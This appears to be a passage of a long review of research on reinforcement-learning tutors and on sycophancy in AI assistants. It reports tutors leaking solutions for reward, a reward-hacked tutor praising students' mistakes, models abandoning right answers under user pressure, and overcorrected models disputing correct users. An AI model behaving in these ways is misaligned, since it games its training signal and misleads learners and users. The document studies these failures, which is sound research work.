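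Suppose the student is working on the fund owner's problem. In one dialogue the tutor says "25 per cent", the student writes 25 in all eight solutions, and the judge rejects the dialogue. In another the tutor only asks questions, the student gets five of the eight right, and the judge accepts the dialogue. With a weight of 0, telling scores 1 and questioning scores 0.625, so training favours telling. With a weight of 0.5, telling scores 0.5 and questioning still scores 0.625, so training favours questioning. With a weight above 1, every accepted dialogue scores higher than every rejected one, even if the student solves nothing.

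The table shows the results on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family measured leakage, in case the tutor had only learned to score well with the judge used in training.

| Penalty weight | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
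| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten dialogues. A penalty weight of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered the solve rate by only about five points. At higher weights the results are uneven, with more leakage at 1.0 than at 0.75, so small differences between rows probably don't mean much.

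A tutor can also hold back too much. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the solve rate from the reward and kept only the judge's verdict, leakage fell to 3.4 per cent, but the student improved by only 7.6 points.

Neither check in step 3 tested whether the tutor's mathematics was right, and in one of the printed dialogues the tutor accepted a wrong answer. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square root key and gets 9. The number was therefore 81, and the correct answer is its square, 6,561. The trained tutor led the student to 81, said that this was the correct answer, added "we're not giving the answer away", and praised the student for working it out. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this dialogue as an example of good guidance, and their example of bad guidance is a dialogue in which another model solved the same problem outright and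 got 6,561.

### Testing the student on a different problem

The reward in this design encourages the tutor to leak solutions, and only the penalty discourages it. A student who can still see the tutor's solution will do well on the same problem, so leaking raises the solve rate. Macina and colleagues, whose paper is named after the assistance dilemma, changed the test so that leaking would no longer increase the reward.

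First, they test the student on a variant of the problem that the tutor never discussed. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 8,671 problems with new numbers or a new story, and kept a variant only if the model got the intended answer when it solved the problem from scratch. A student who has discussed the prime factors of 85,085 might have to add up the prime factors of 34,034. For the fund problem, the variant might be about a shop whose sales fall by 40 per cent, so repeating "25 per cent" would be wrong.

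Second, they replace everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)" before the test, so the student sees only its own messages.

Third, everything the tutor says in the dialogue must be correct, and none of it may give away the solution. Even a leading question can count as giving it away. "What is 20 divided by 80?" would probably fail, since it leaves the student only the arithmetic. So would the last in a series of graded hints. The tutor may still show a method on a different example, which leaves some room for the worked examples that Clark and colleagues recommend.

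The reward is the student's learning gain:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the share of 16 attempts at the variant that the student gets right without any tutoring, and $p_{\text{post}}$ is the share after the dialogue. If the student goes from 4 right to 10, the gain is

$$\frac{0.625 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.5$$

because the student has closed half the gap to a perfect score. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference, so a drop from 4 right to 2 scores −0.125. A dialogue that breaks either requirement scores −0.2 whatever the student learned.

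Messages longer than 150 tokens (words or parts of words) also reduce the reward. A tutor whose messages all ran to 300 tokens would keep only half of any gain. A separate limit applies to the private reasoning the tutor writes before it replies.

### Why the tutor still gave answers away

Macina and colleagues expected the unseen variant and the hidden words to keep the tutor from being rewarded for giving away the answer. To see what each part contributed, they trained a small tutor (4 billion parameters) with one part missing at a time. The last column shows how often a separate model scored the tutor's reply higher than what a human teacher had written at the same point in a real dialogue.

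| Version | Simulated learning gain | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two requirements | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the unseen variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the two requirements, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, and the student's gain barely changed. Handing it over no longer helped but didn't hurt either, so training did not discourage it.

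Hiding the tutor's words also doesn't always keep the answer out of the test. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so it still appeared in the student's words. Macina and colleagues responded by having the judge reject tutors that dictate.

The 13 per cent in the last row is misleading. That tutor often reasoned for so long that it ran out of space to reply, so 27 per cent of its messages reached the student empty and couldn't give anything away. The whole comparison also rests on one training run per version, at one model size.

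The simulated gain was a poor way to compare tutors in general. An untrained 14-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 98 per cent of its dialogues and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 5 per cent, yet their gains were similar, at 0.19 and 0.21. Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts, whatever the tutor does. Macina and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claims about teaching quality on other tests.

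Training substantially reduced leakage only in the 14-billion-parameter model, from 98 to 32 per cent. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, leaked in 9 per cent of dialogues before and after training, but its simulated gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

Leakage figures from different papers can't be compared. Macina and colleagues also tested a tutor from the 2025 project, whose penalty weight they didn't report, and found that it leaked in 83 per cent of dialogues. The untrained model it came from leaked in 93 per cent of dialogues in this test but only 29 per cent in the original one. Most of the difference between the two tests therefore comes from a new judge, a stricter definition and other changes to the set-up.

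### What the trained tutor does more and less often

Macina and colleagues used the TutorMoments benchmark to see how training changed the 27-billion-parameter tutor's style. The benchmark continues conversations from real tutoring transcripts with a simulated student. A judge sorted the tutor's moves into 13 types.

| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
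| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one conversation, a student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. Katie's added 2 each time and Tom's doubled. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student which option to click. The trained one asked what the key difference was, and the student explained it.

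The requirements penalize giving students answers, so the tutor predictably supplied fewer. It also asked for justification more often, which is more interesting because no part of the reward is tied to such requests. If only the student's own words carry over to the test, the tutor does better by getting the student to write down reasoning that will work again. But the tutor did not discover this entirely by itself, because its training instructions included the claim that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words.

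During training, the share of moves that set the student independent work fell to zero. Good tutors withdraw their help as a student improves, which benefits the student over several problems. But each training dialogue covered one problem and ended in a test, so letting the student work alone could not increase the tutor's reward. A tutor trained this way would question the fund owner carefully about the 20 per cent but never set a follow-up problem about a 40 per cent fall.

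The trained tutor was also worse at stopping. It ended 53 per cent of its dialogues itself, down from 82 per cent before training, and the rest ran until they reached the limit. Pupils in the British trial of LearnLM minded when the tutor didn't stop, a reaction that simulated students don't have.

Training over longer sessions might bring independent work back. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) divides tutoring between a small program, trained by reinforcement learning to choose the next topic, and a language model that discusses the topic with the student. With this setup, 78 to 82 per cent of simulated students completed a whole curriculum within 100 turns, depending on the language model. When Gemini 3 Flash did both jobs, 23 per cent did, slightly fewer than when topics were chosen at random.

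A developer with a strong model may gain more from better instructions than from any of this training. With an ordinary prompt, the trained 27-billion-parameter tutor scored 0.44 out of 1 on TutorMoments for pressing students to reason rigorously, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (0.48). When the prompt also stated the marking criteria, Claude scored 0.92 and the trained tutor 0.67. Telling a model how it will be marked makes the test easier, but a developer can put the same criteria in a real product's instructions. The trained tutor's clearest advantage was that it was cheaper to run, since it used less than half as much private reasoning as any of the other models under the ordinary prompt.

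### Rewarding what looks like good teaching

Both designs so far reward the tutor at least partly for what the student can do afterwards. Other researchers have a model read the dialogue and reward the tutor for teaching well. This is easier to apply to subjects without a single right answer, but the tutor may learn to do what the model rates highly instead of what helps the student.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a mathematics tutor on eight scores: accuracy, leakage, completeness, clarity, questioning, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student and emotional support. Averaging the raw scores would let the one that varies most dominate. If nearly every dialogue got the same mark for emotional support while the marks for leakage varied widely, leakage would decide which dialogues training favoured. Chang and colleagues therefore measure how many standard deviations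 each score lies above or below the average for dialogues on the same problem, then average the results.

They define leakage more flexibly than Macina and colleagues do. Giving the answer counts as leakage only if it comes too early, and the tutor may explain when the student has made enough attempts, remains stuck or asks for an explanation. Asher and colleagues' tutor followed a similar rule.

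Reinforcement learning raised PEARL's average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but the judge's scores also rewarded unnecessary length, and dialogues grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. After Chang and colleagues added a length penalty and made two changes to how they combined the scores, dialogues shrank to 6.9 rounds and the average rose to 92.9.

That judge was also used in training, and it overrated PEARL. It scored PEARL slightly above GPT-5.1 (92.9 against 91.8), but an outside model scored GPT-5.1 higher (85.7 against 84.2). Experienced teachers, who compared dialogues without knowing which tutor was which, also preferred GPT-5.1, choosing it in 52 per cent of comparisons and PEARL in 38 per cent. Training did help, since the teachers preferred PEARL to the model it started from by 64 per cent to 31.

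Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, rewarded simpler signs of good teaching in a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{cog}} + \beta R_{\text{eng}} - \gamma R_{\text{dir}}$$

The first term compares the tutor's reply with the child's message on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking that runs from remembering to creating. If a child asks a level 1 question and the tutor replies at level 4, the term is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The second term rewards features that tend to keep children talking, such as analogies and rhetorical questions. The third penalizes the tutor for using key scientific words before the child does.

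The tutor did best when trained without the penalty. It leaked key terms in 13.3 per cent of dialogues, compared with 23.3 per cent when trained with it, and got the simulated child to state the idea more often (63 per cent against 43). Wang and colleagues think the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints.

This is a possible explanation, but the test had only 30 questions. The difference in leakage (4 dialogues against 7) could easily be chance, and so could the difference in success (19 against 13). The explanation doesn't contradict Macina and colleagues' finding that a tutor needs a rule against handing over the whole solution, because the rule here covers individual words.

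Avoiding a word is an odd goal, because a child who has never heard the word "photosynthesis" can't come up with it by answering questions. The simulated child was a language model that almost certainly knew the word already.

Tio and colleagues tried a similar approach as a side experiment and decided not to use the result. A judge gave the tutor one point for each of five qualities, including stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The tutor learned to open almost every message with praise and a restatement of what the student had said, such as "That's a great insight! You mentioned that…" This is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

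The tutor sometimes praised mistakes. When a student suggested that Pythagoras' theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two sides, it called the idea a great insight. Tio and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such cases and found 40 in about 148,000 words from their own tutor, and 83 in about 135,000 words from SocraticLM, an earlier tutoring model. They suspect that rewarding encouragement causes the problem. Their figures can't confirm this, because they checked fewer than 1,000 words from each of the two untrained models and found one error in each. Still, a tutor trained never to discourage anyone could easily become sycophantic, which would defeat the purpose of an assistant meant to challenge mistakes.

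### Whether simulated students learn like people

No human learners took part in training or testing these tutors, so their value depends on how well simulated students predict what people will learn.

There is some evidence that simulated student replies look real. Chang and colleagues took 1,000 real tutoring conversations, cut each one just before a student's message, and had their simulator write a reply. Experts who saw the real and simulated replies side by side picked the real one 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They picked the real one 63.3 and 65.3 per cent of the time with two older simulators.

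A single reply is a limited test, and the simulated students look less realistic over a whole conversation. In Chang and colleagues' simulator, 2.9 per cent of replies showed frustration or disengagement and 1.6 per cent were off topic or inattentive. Replies from the two older simulators never showed frustration. In the Khanmigo trial, more than a fifth of students' messages were off-task, minimal or requests for the answer, though the categories don't match exactly. Real students also usually ignored the tutor after a mistake, which none of these simulated students can do. Macina and colleagues told theirs that a test was coming and that it was best to cooperate with the teacher. Training with such students doesn't teach a tutor to recognise when a person has had enough.

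Making simulated students more varied helps only partly. Chang and colleagues' simulator tracks what each student knows and gives students different levels of traits such as attention and perseverance. Macina and colleagues did not have a model act confused, because they think acted mistakes are unconvincing and students simulated this way learn unnaturally well. Their simulated student makes its own real mistakes instead, but a language model's mistakes in algebra may differ from a 14-year-old's.

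PEARL improved on its starting model by 11 to 15 points with all three student simulators, which suggests it had not just adapted to one of them. The simulators could still share the same faults, since all three are language models playing cooperative pupils.

A simulated student can look real without learning like a person. The one in Macina and colleagues' design doesn't change during a lesson. It "learns" only in the sense that it has useful text in front of it when it takes the test. It doesn't forget overnight, so a delayed test would be meaningless. Sweller's case for telling novices the answer depends on the limits of human working memory, which this simulated student doesn't have. Tio and colleagues' simulated student is even simpler. It masters a topic after a hidden number of successful exchanges, whatever the tutor says in them. This may be enough for studying the order of topics,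 but it can't show which kind of help teaches more.

Hiding the tutor's words goes further and assumes part of what the test is meant to measure. The student keeps its own writing but none of the tutor's, so a clear explanation can earn credit only through what the student writes afterwards. But people remember things they are told, as the pupils in Chi and colleagues' experiment did. If a tutor trained with hidden words asks more questions, that results from the test's design and isn't evidence that questions teach people more.

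One comparison suggests that gains with simulated students can be a poor guide to how well a model teaches real ones. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests, Google's LearnLM 2.0 raised the simulated student's solve rate by only 4.3 points, compared with 33.1 for GPT-4o, and gave away the answer in fewer than 1 per cent of dialogues. A developer who looked only at solve rates would have rejected LearnLM. Yet in the British classroom trial, pupils did better after chatting with LearnLM than after reading a hint. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the trial may have used a different version of LearnLM, human tutors checked its messages, and the trial did not test GPT-4o.

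A better check would be to have people learn with several of these tutors and see whether the tutors rank in the same order. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' versions with penalty weights of 0, 0.75 and 1.5 would suit this well, because they start from the same model and differ mainly in how readily they give the solution. Researchers could randomly assign learners to one of the three versions and, a week later, test everyone on new problems without help. If learners who used the version that nearly always gives the solution did as well as the others, developers would have little reason to pay for the rest of the training.

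## Training a model to disagree only when it should

Training rewards a tutor model when a simulated student solves a problem with a known answer. Most claims people make to an assistant have no answer key, and nobody tests the user afterwards. An assistant also has to judge whether the user is wrong, while a tutor's student nearly always has a problem left to solve.

Users tend to rate an assistant lower for disagreeing, even when it is more accurate, so rewarding a model for user approval could discourage it from disagreeing when it should. Rewarding disagreement would be no better, since a model could earn the reward by disputing everything.

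### Four possible outcomes

| | The user is wrong | The user is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant challenges the claim** | It catches an error | It disputes a correct claim |
| **The assistant accepts the claim** | It misses an error | It agrees correctly |

An assistant may miss a user's error because it is sycophantic or because it cannot work out the right answer. Training or telling a model not to be sycophantic can cause the opposite mistake, called overcorrection, in which the model disagrees with users who are right.

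How often an assistant agrees with users doesn't show whether it challenges the right claims. Suppose users make 100 claims and 20 are wrong. An assistant that challenges only those 20 agrees with users 80 per cent of the time, and so does one that accepts all 20 and challenges 20 correct claims.

Developers need to know how often a model challenges wrong claims and, separately, how often it challenges right ones. Even a low rate of challenging right claims matters if users are usually right. If 20 of 100 claims were wrong, an assistant that challenged 90 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the right ones would make 26 challenges, 8 of them to people who were right. If only 5 of the claims were wrong, about two-thirds of its challenges would be mistaken.

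### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

A model also has to decide what to do when the user disagrees with its correction. Suppose the fund owner started with £10,000, and the assistant has said that the fund needs to rise by 25 per cent. If the owner replies, "I still think it's 20," the assistant has no reason to change its answer. But the owner might say, "I forgot to mention that I'm getting £400 back in fees." A 20 per cent rise would then be enough, because it would take the fund from £8,000 to £9,600 and the refund would make up the rest.

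In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested these two situations separately. They asked four small open models questions about facts, common misconceptions and arithmetic. When a model was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, the researchers gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. They also tried presenting the same note as the user's own opinion.

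| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected it when the user said the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models were less likely to accept good evidence when it came from the user. Yet both Llama models gave in to unsupported pressure more than 70 per cent of the time, and Gemma did so about half the time.

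Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, making the better reply in each pair more likely. They used some pairs to train the models to keep a right answer under pressure, and others to train them to change a wrong answer when given evidence. The next table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's results changed, in percentage points, on one of the four datasets, which tests fact-checking.

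| Training data | Giving in to pressure | Accepting a note | Accepting the same evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training against pressure alone mostly made this model stubborn. Adding examples of good evidence kept most of the improvement and removed the harm.

Across the four models and four datasets, training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours in only 9 of 16 cases. Training only to resist pressure made both Llama models and Gemma worse at using evidence on three of the four datasets. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure well to begin with, gave in more often on all four datasets after this training. Llama-3.1-8B, however, improved in both ways on a dataset about obscure facts after the same training, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

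The evidence in this experiment always supported the right answer, so a model that believed anything labelled a reference note would have scored perfectly on accepting evidence. Real users also bring weak arguments and misleading articles, and the experiment doesn't show whether training on both kinds of example would help a model tell these from good evidence.

### The same trade-off in larger models

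Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer that differed from the model's own. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source that the researchers described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 27 per cent when it came from a trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

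Opus looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet, but it also followed a textbook much less often. The suggestion was correct on half the questions, so a model that followed only correct suggestions would have scored 50 per cent. Opus must have rejected many useful corrections, and Sonnet must have accepted nearly all the false suggestions.

Instructions not to be sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they made models less likely to follow both the user and the trustworthy sources. The larger the drop for the user, the larger it tended to be for the sources (a correlation of 0.87).

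Shapira and colleagues also told models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see their answer. The user's false suggestion had about as much influence as before. This suggests that models don't agree only to please the reader, although training on people's approval may still have given them the habit. Shapira and colleagues think factual sycophancy is mainly giving a user's unsupported word too much weight as evidence.

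They propose judging a change of mind by the evidence the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right, because good sources are sometimes wrong and guesses are sometimes right. This standard is also more practical for claims like the café owner's, because nobody can know the café's sales in advance. An assistant should take the 5 per cent estimate more seriously if the owner spent a week counting customers, even if the café later fails.

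### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

The simplest remedy is an instruction, but it can make things worse. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. They added a remark implying that the answer was yes, or the same remark implying that it was no, and measured how far this moved the model's answers:

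$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes, when the user leans towards yes})}{P(\text{yes, when the user leans towards no})}$$

(They also add a tiny constant to each probability to avoid dividing by zero.) If a model says yes 60 per cent of the time when the user leans towards yes and 30 per cent when the user leans towards no, $S$ is $\log_{10} 2$, or about 0.3. A score of zero means the user's remark made no difference, and a negative score means the model tended to oppose the user's suggestion.

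Most scores were positive and rose with the user's certainty, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. When users sounded certain, its average score was −0.35, meaning it said yes to users who were sure the answer was yes less than half as often as to users who were sure it was no.

Bhalla and Gligorić then told the models, "Do not be sycophantic." Llama 4 Scout agreed with users more than before, while Claude Haiku disagreed with them more. Bhalla and Gligorić are inconsistent about Claude Opus 4.6. They write in their discussion that it overcorrected too, but they report in their results that it moved closer to zero without reaching it.

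These questions have no agreed answer, so a negative score doesn't show that the model disputed correct claims. But a model that tends to disagree with whatever a confident user says will sometimes disagree when the user is right.

A longer prompt worked better for most models. It contained ten examples in which a model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, answers from general knowledge, ignores the user's view and only then decides. This brought most scores close to zero, but Claude Haiku still leaned against users, scoring −0.37 when they sounded certain. Bhalla and Gligorić also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 real evidence for or against a claim, and found that it still took the evidence into account with the longer prompt.

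The longer prompt let a model reason before answering, whereas the simple instruction required a single-word answer, so the comparison doesn't show that imagining the opposite suggestion caused the improvement.

### Giving the model room to think again

How much a model can write before it answers strongly affects how it responds to pushback. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct and incorrect answers alike. The models could then write up to either 96 or 1,024 tokens before answering again.

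With the short limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 per cent of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With the long limit, it corrected 43 per cent and abandoned 14 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The longer limit improved accuracy because the model corrected many more mistakes, although it was no better at keeping its right answers.

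The overall effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is its initial accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

For Qwen3-4B with the long limit, this is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. Pushback helps only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, which is 76 per cent here.

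Asking "Are you sure?" can therefore improve the accuracy of a model that rarely makes mistakes only slightly, but can reduce it a lot. Suppose an assistant gets percentage problems right 99 per cent of the time and, when challenged, would correct 43 per cent of its mistakes. The fund owner's pushback would improve its accuracy only if it abandoned fewer than one in 200 of its right answers. The assistant should check the sum again but change the figure only if it finds an error.

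Lee thinks the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from tests that cut models off before they finish reasoning. Lee changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity to keep it from abandoning right answers. When made to answer without reasoning, the changed model never abandoned a right answer, but it corrected only 1.5 per cent of its mistakes, down from 13.8. Lee didn't repeat this test on Qwen3-4B with full replies. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the user never gave a reason for doubting their answers, so the results may not apply to a large assistant facing a real argument.

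### How the user words the claim

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of the user's message, not whether assistants should ask questions instead of stating things. They wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" They turned each question into statements, some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced".

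GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the versions, and two other copies of the newer models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Scores were close to zero for questions, higher for statements, and higher still when the user expressed a belief or a conviction. "I believe" also led to more sycophancy than "the user believes".

Part of this difference comes from how the study measured sycophancy. It scored replies for excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, but someone who only asks about pasta hasn't given the model an opinion to agree with. The scores were also low overall, with a median of 1. The questions had no right answers, so a lower score doesn't mean a more accurate reply.

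Still, the result suggests a simple fix. Dubois and colleagues told models to rewrite the user's statement as a question and then answer it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic, especially when a separate model did the rewriting. An assistant could turn the fund owner's claim into "Does a 20 per cent rise reverse a 20 per cent fall?" and answer no.

Rewriting can also remove important information. "My statin is giving me muscle pain, so I'm going to stop taking it" might become "Can statins cause muscle pain?" The correct answer is yes, but answering only that question could encourage the user to stop the drug without talking to a doctor. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could change what a user means, particularly in medical conversations.

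### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for its models, has addressed this problem since at least February 2025. techyes reported that, under the version published that month, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however someone phrases a question, and politely correct false statements instead of playing along. OpenAI's Joanne Jang said at the time that users shouldn't have to "carefully engineer their prompt" to keep the model from simply agreeing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

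The guidelines also limit how far a model should push. OpenAI said that under the 2025 version, models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, gives "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as a reason for having models follow users' instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. An assistant following these principles would tell the café owner that 5 per cent isn't enough to break even, then help with the plan if the owner still wanted to go ahead.

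Models don't always follow the guidelines. In tests OpenAI published in March 2026, its models complied with the Model Spec as a whole 72 to 89 per cent of the time.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic defines honesty partly as a model saying only what it believes and expressing appropriate uncertainty. Anthropic also tests whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in.

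In a 2026 study quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic used a program to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The program checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

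These criteria would identify an assistant that flatters people. But none of them measures whether Claude changed its position when the user gave a good reason, so a stubborn model could score well. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to maximize such a score might make it stubborn.

### What the training data would need

Training examples should include true and false claims that are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, the data should pair the fund owner's mistake with a user who says, just as confidently, "My fund fell 20 per cent, so a 25 per cent rise will put me back where I started." The right reply is to confirm it. If every confident claim about percentages in the data is wrong, a model can learn to dispute such claims without doing the arithmetic.

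The examples should also continue after the user objects. Some users should only repeat themselves, some should give good evidence, and some should give bad evidence that sounds convincing. Ma and colleagues came closest to this by training on both pressure and good evidence, but they left out the bad evidence.

Developers shouldn't train a model to take a firm position on claims it can't judge. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt to train models to ignore a user's opinion when deciding whether a claim is true. The training worked best after the researchers removed claims the model couldn't judge. Otherwise, it could teach a model to contradict people without knowing whether they are wrong. A model should learn to respond to such claims by saying that it isn't sure or asking for the information it needs.

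The reward should reflect the cost of each mistake. Suppose that catching an error is worth $B$, that challenging a correct claim costs $H$, and that the model thinks the claim is wrong with probability $p$. A challenge is worthwhile on average when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If catching an error does four times as much good as a mistaken challenge does harm, the model should challenge the user whenever it estimates that the chance of an error is above 20 per cent. If the good and the harm are equal, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A developer still has to choose these values, and approval ratings are a poor guide because an unwelcome correction lowers them even when it saves the user money.

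This also explains why the training examples need to include both telling and asking. Wrongly telling the café owner that the estimate is too high does more harm than asking where it came from, so the assistant needs less doubt to ask than to tell. For the fund owner, the assistant is almost certain and the user has no information that would change the sum, so the assistant should give the figure. Some replies, such as those to the statin user, should both tell and ask. If the examples include questions only when the user is wrong, the model may learn to use questions as a polite way to disagree.

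Where possible, the reward should depend on what happens after the reply. For the fund owner, a developer could check whether the person later works out the gain needed to recover from a 40 per cent fall, much as tutor models are now tested on a problem they haven't discussed. For someone making a decision, the developer could ask whether they understood the main risk and, a month later, whether they still found the advice useful. The reward shouldn't depend on changing the person's mind, because a good reply may leave a sound decision unchanged.

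Developers can check whether a model treats users consistently even on questions that no later test can settle, such as whether voting should be compulsory. They could give the model the same arguments from a supporter and from an opponent and check whether its assessment changes with the user's opinion, as Bhalla and Gligorić did with yes-or-no answers. Then they could keep the opinion the same and replace a reliable turnout study with a poor one. The model's assessment of the evidence should change only in the second test, so a model that ignored users completely would pass the first but fail the second.

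## Telling when a challenge helps and when it annoys

A model that challenges the right claims still has to choose each time between asking a question and making a statement, usually without knowing how the user will react. People who find out they are wrong are often confused at first. In tutoring, students sometimes learn from that confusion and sometimes give up.

### When confusion leads to learning

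*Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes confusion as what people feel when new information doesn't fit what they already believe. Someone who thinks heavy objects fall faster will probably be confused to see an elephant and a pebble hit the ground together. The feeling is unpleasant, but it draws attention to the mismatch and gives the person a reason to think about it. D'Mello and Graesser believe that this thinking, rather than the confusion itself, produces the learning.

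D'Mello and Graesser, in *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning*, proposed a model of how people's emotions change when they meet an obstacle. A person absorbed in a task becomes confused, then becomes absorbed again if they get past the obstacle. Otherwise they become frustrated and, if the frustration continues, eventually bored. In their 2014 chapter they describe a "zone of optimal confusion", in which the obstacle is big enough to notice but not bewildering, and the confusion lasts long enough to make a person think but ends before frustration sets in. They have not measured the limits of this zone, which probably depend on the person and the task.

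In one experiment, people studied how everyday devices work and then tried to explain a fault, such as a doorbell that gave a short ding and went silent. Afterwards they watched videos of their own faces and rated how confused they had been at each moment. Some became confused for a while and then partly recovered, while others grew steadily more confused. Those who partly recovered did better on a comprehension test, though they may have understood the devices better to begin with.

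The evidence that confusion leads to frustration and then to boredom is weak. Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, in *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, reviewed 15 studies of how students move from one emotion to another. Only studies by D'Mello and his colleagues, all with American undergraduates, had found that confusion led to frustration more often than expected by chance.

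Part of the problem was statistical. These studies measured how much more likely an emotion was after another one than it was in general:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{next} \mid \text{current}) - P(\text{next})}{1 - P(\text{next})}$$

Researchers treated any value of $L$ reliably above zero as a real pattern, but some had first removed every case in which a student stayed in the same state. If four states are equally common and a student has to change state, each of the other three has a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 overall. $L$ is then (1/3 − 1/4)/(3/4), or 1/9, by chance alone. When Karumbaiah and colleagues corrected this mistake and reanalysed ten data sets, the results did not match the model.

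An assistant shouldn't assume that a confused user is about to become frustrated. Boredom may be more of a concern, since *Better to be frustrated than bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2010) describes "vicious cycles" in which bored students stay bored for long periods.

Findings also differ on whether confused students learn more. Among 34 students using AutoTutor, the conversational tutor, confusion was the only emotion that predicted learning. But *More confusion and frustration, better learning* found, despite its title, that students who showed more confusion and frustration while using a tutoring system for decimals did worse on both an immediate and a delayed test.

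What students do when they are confused may explain some of the disagreement. *Emotions in Action* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2026) studied 122 middle-school students playing Crystal Island, a game about finding the cause of a disease outbreak. Students who responded to difficult moments by organising their findings, looking something up or testing a hypothesis tended to learn more. Those who wandered around the island tended to have lower knowledge and motivation. Students who already knew more may have found it easier to respond well, so this doesn't show that the responses caused the learning. It does suggest that, after a challenge, an assistant should look for signs that the user is working on the problem, even if they sound confused. A fund owner's reply of "So is it 20 per cent of the 80?" is one such sign.

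### Two characters who disagree

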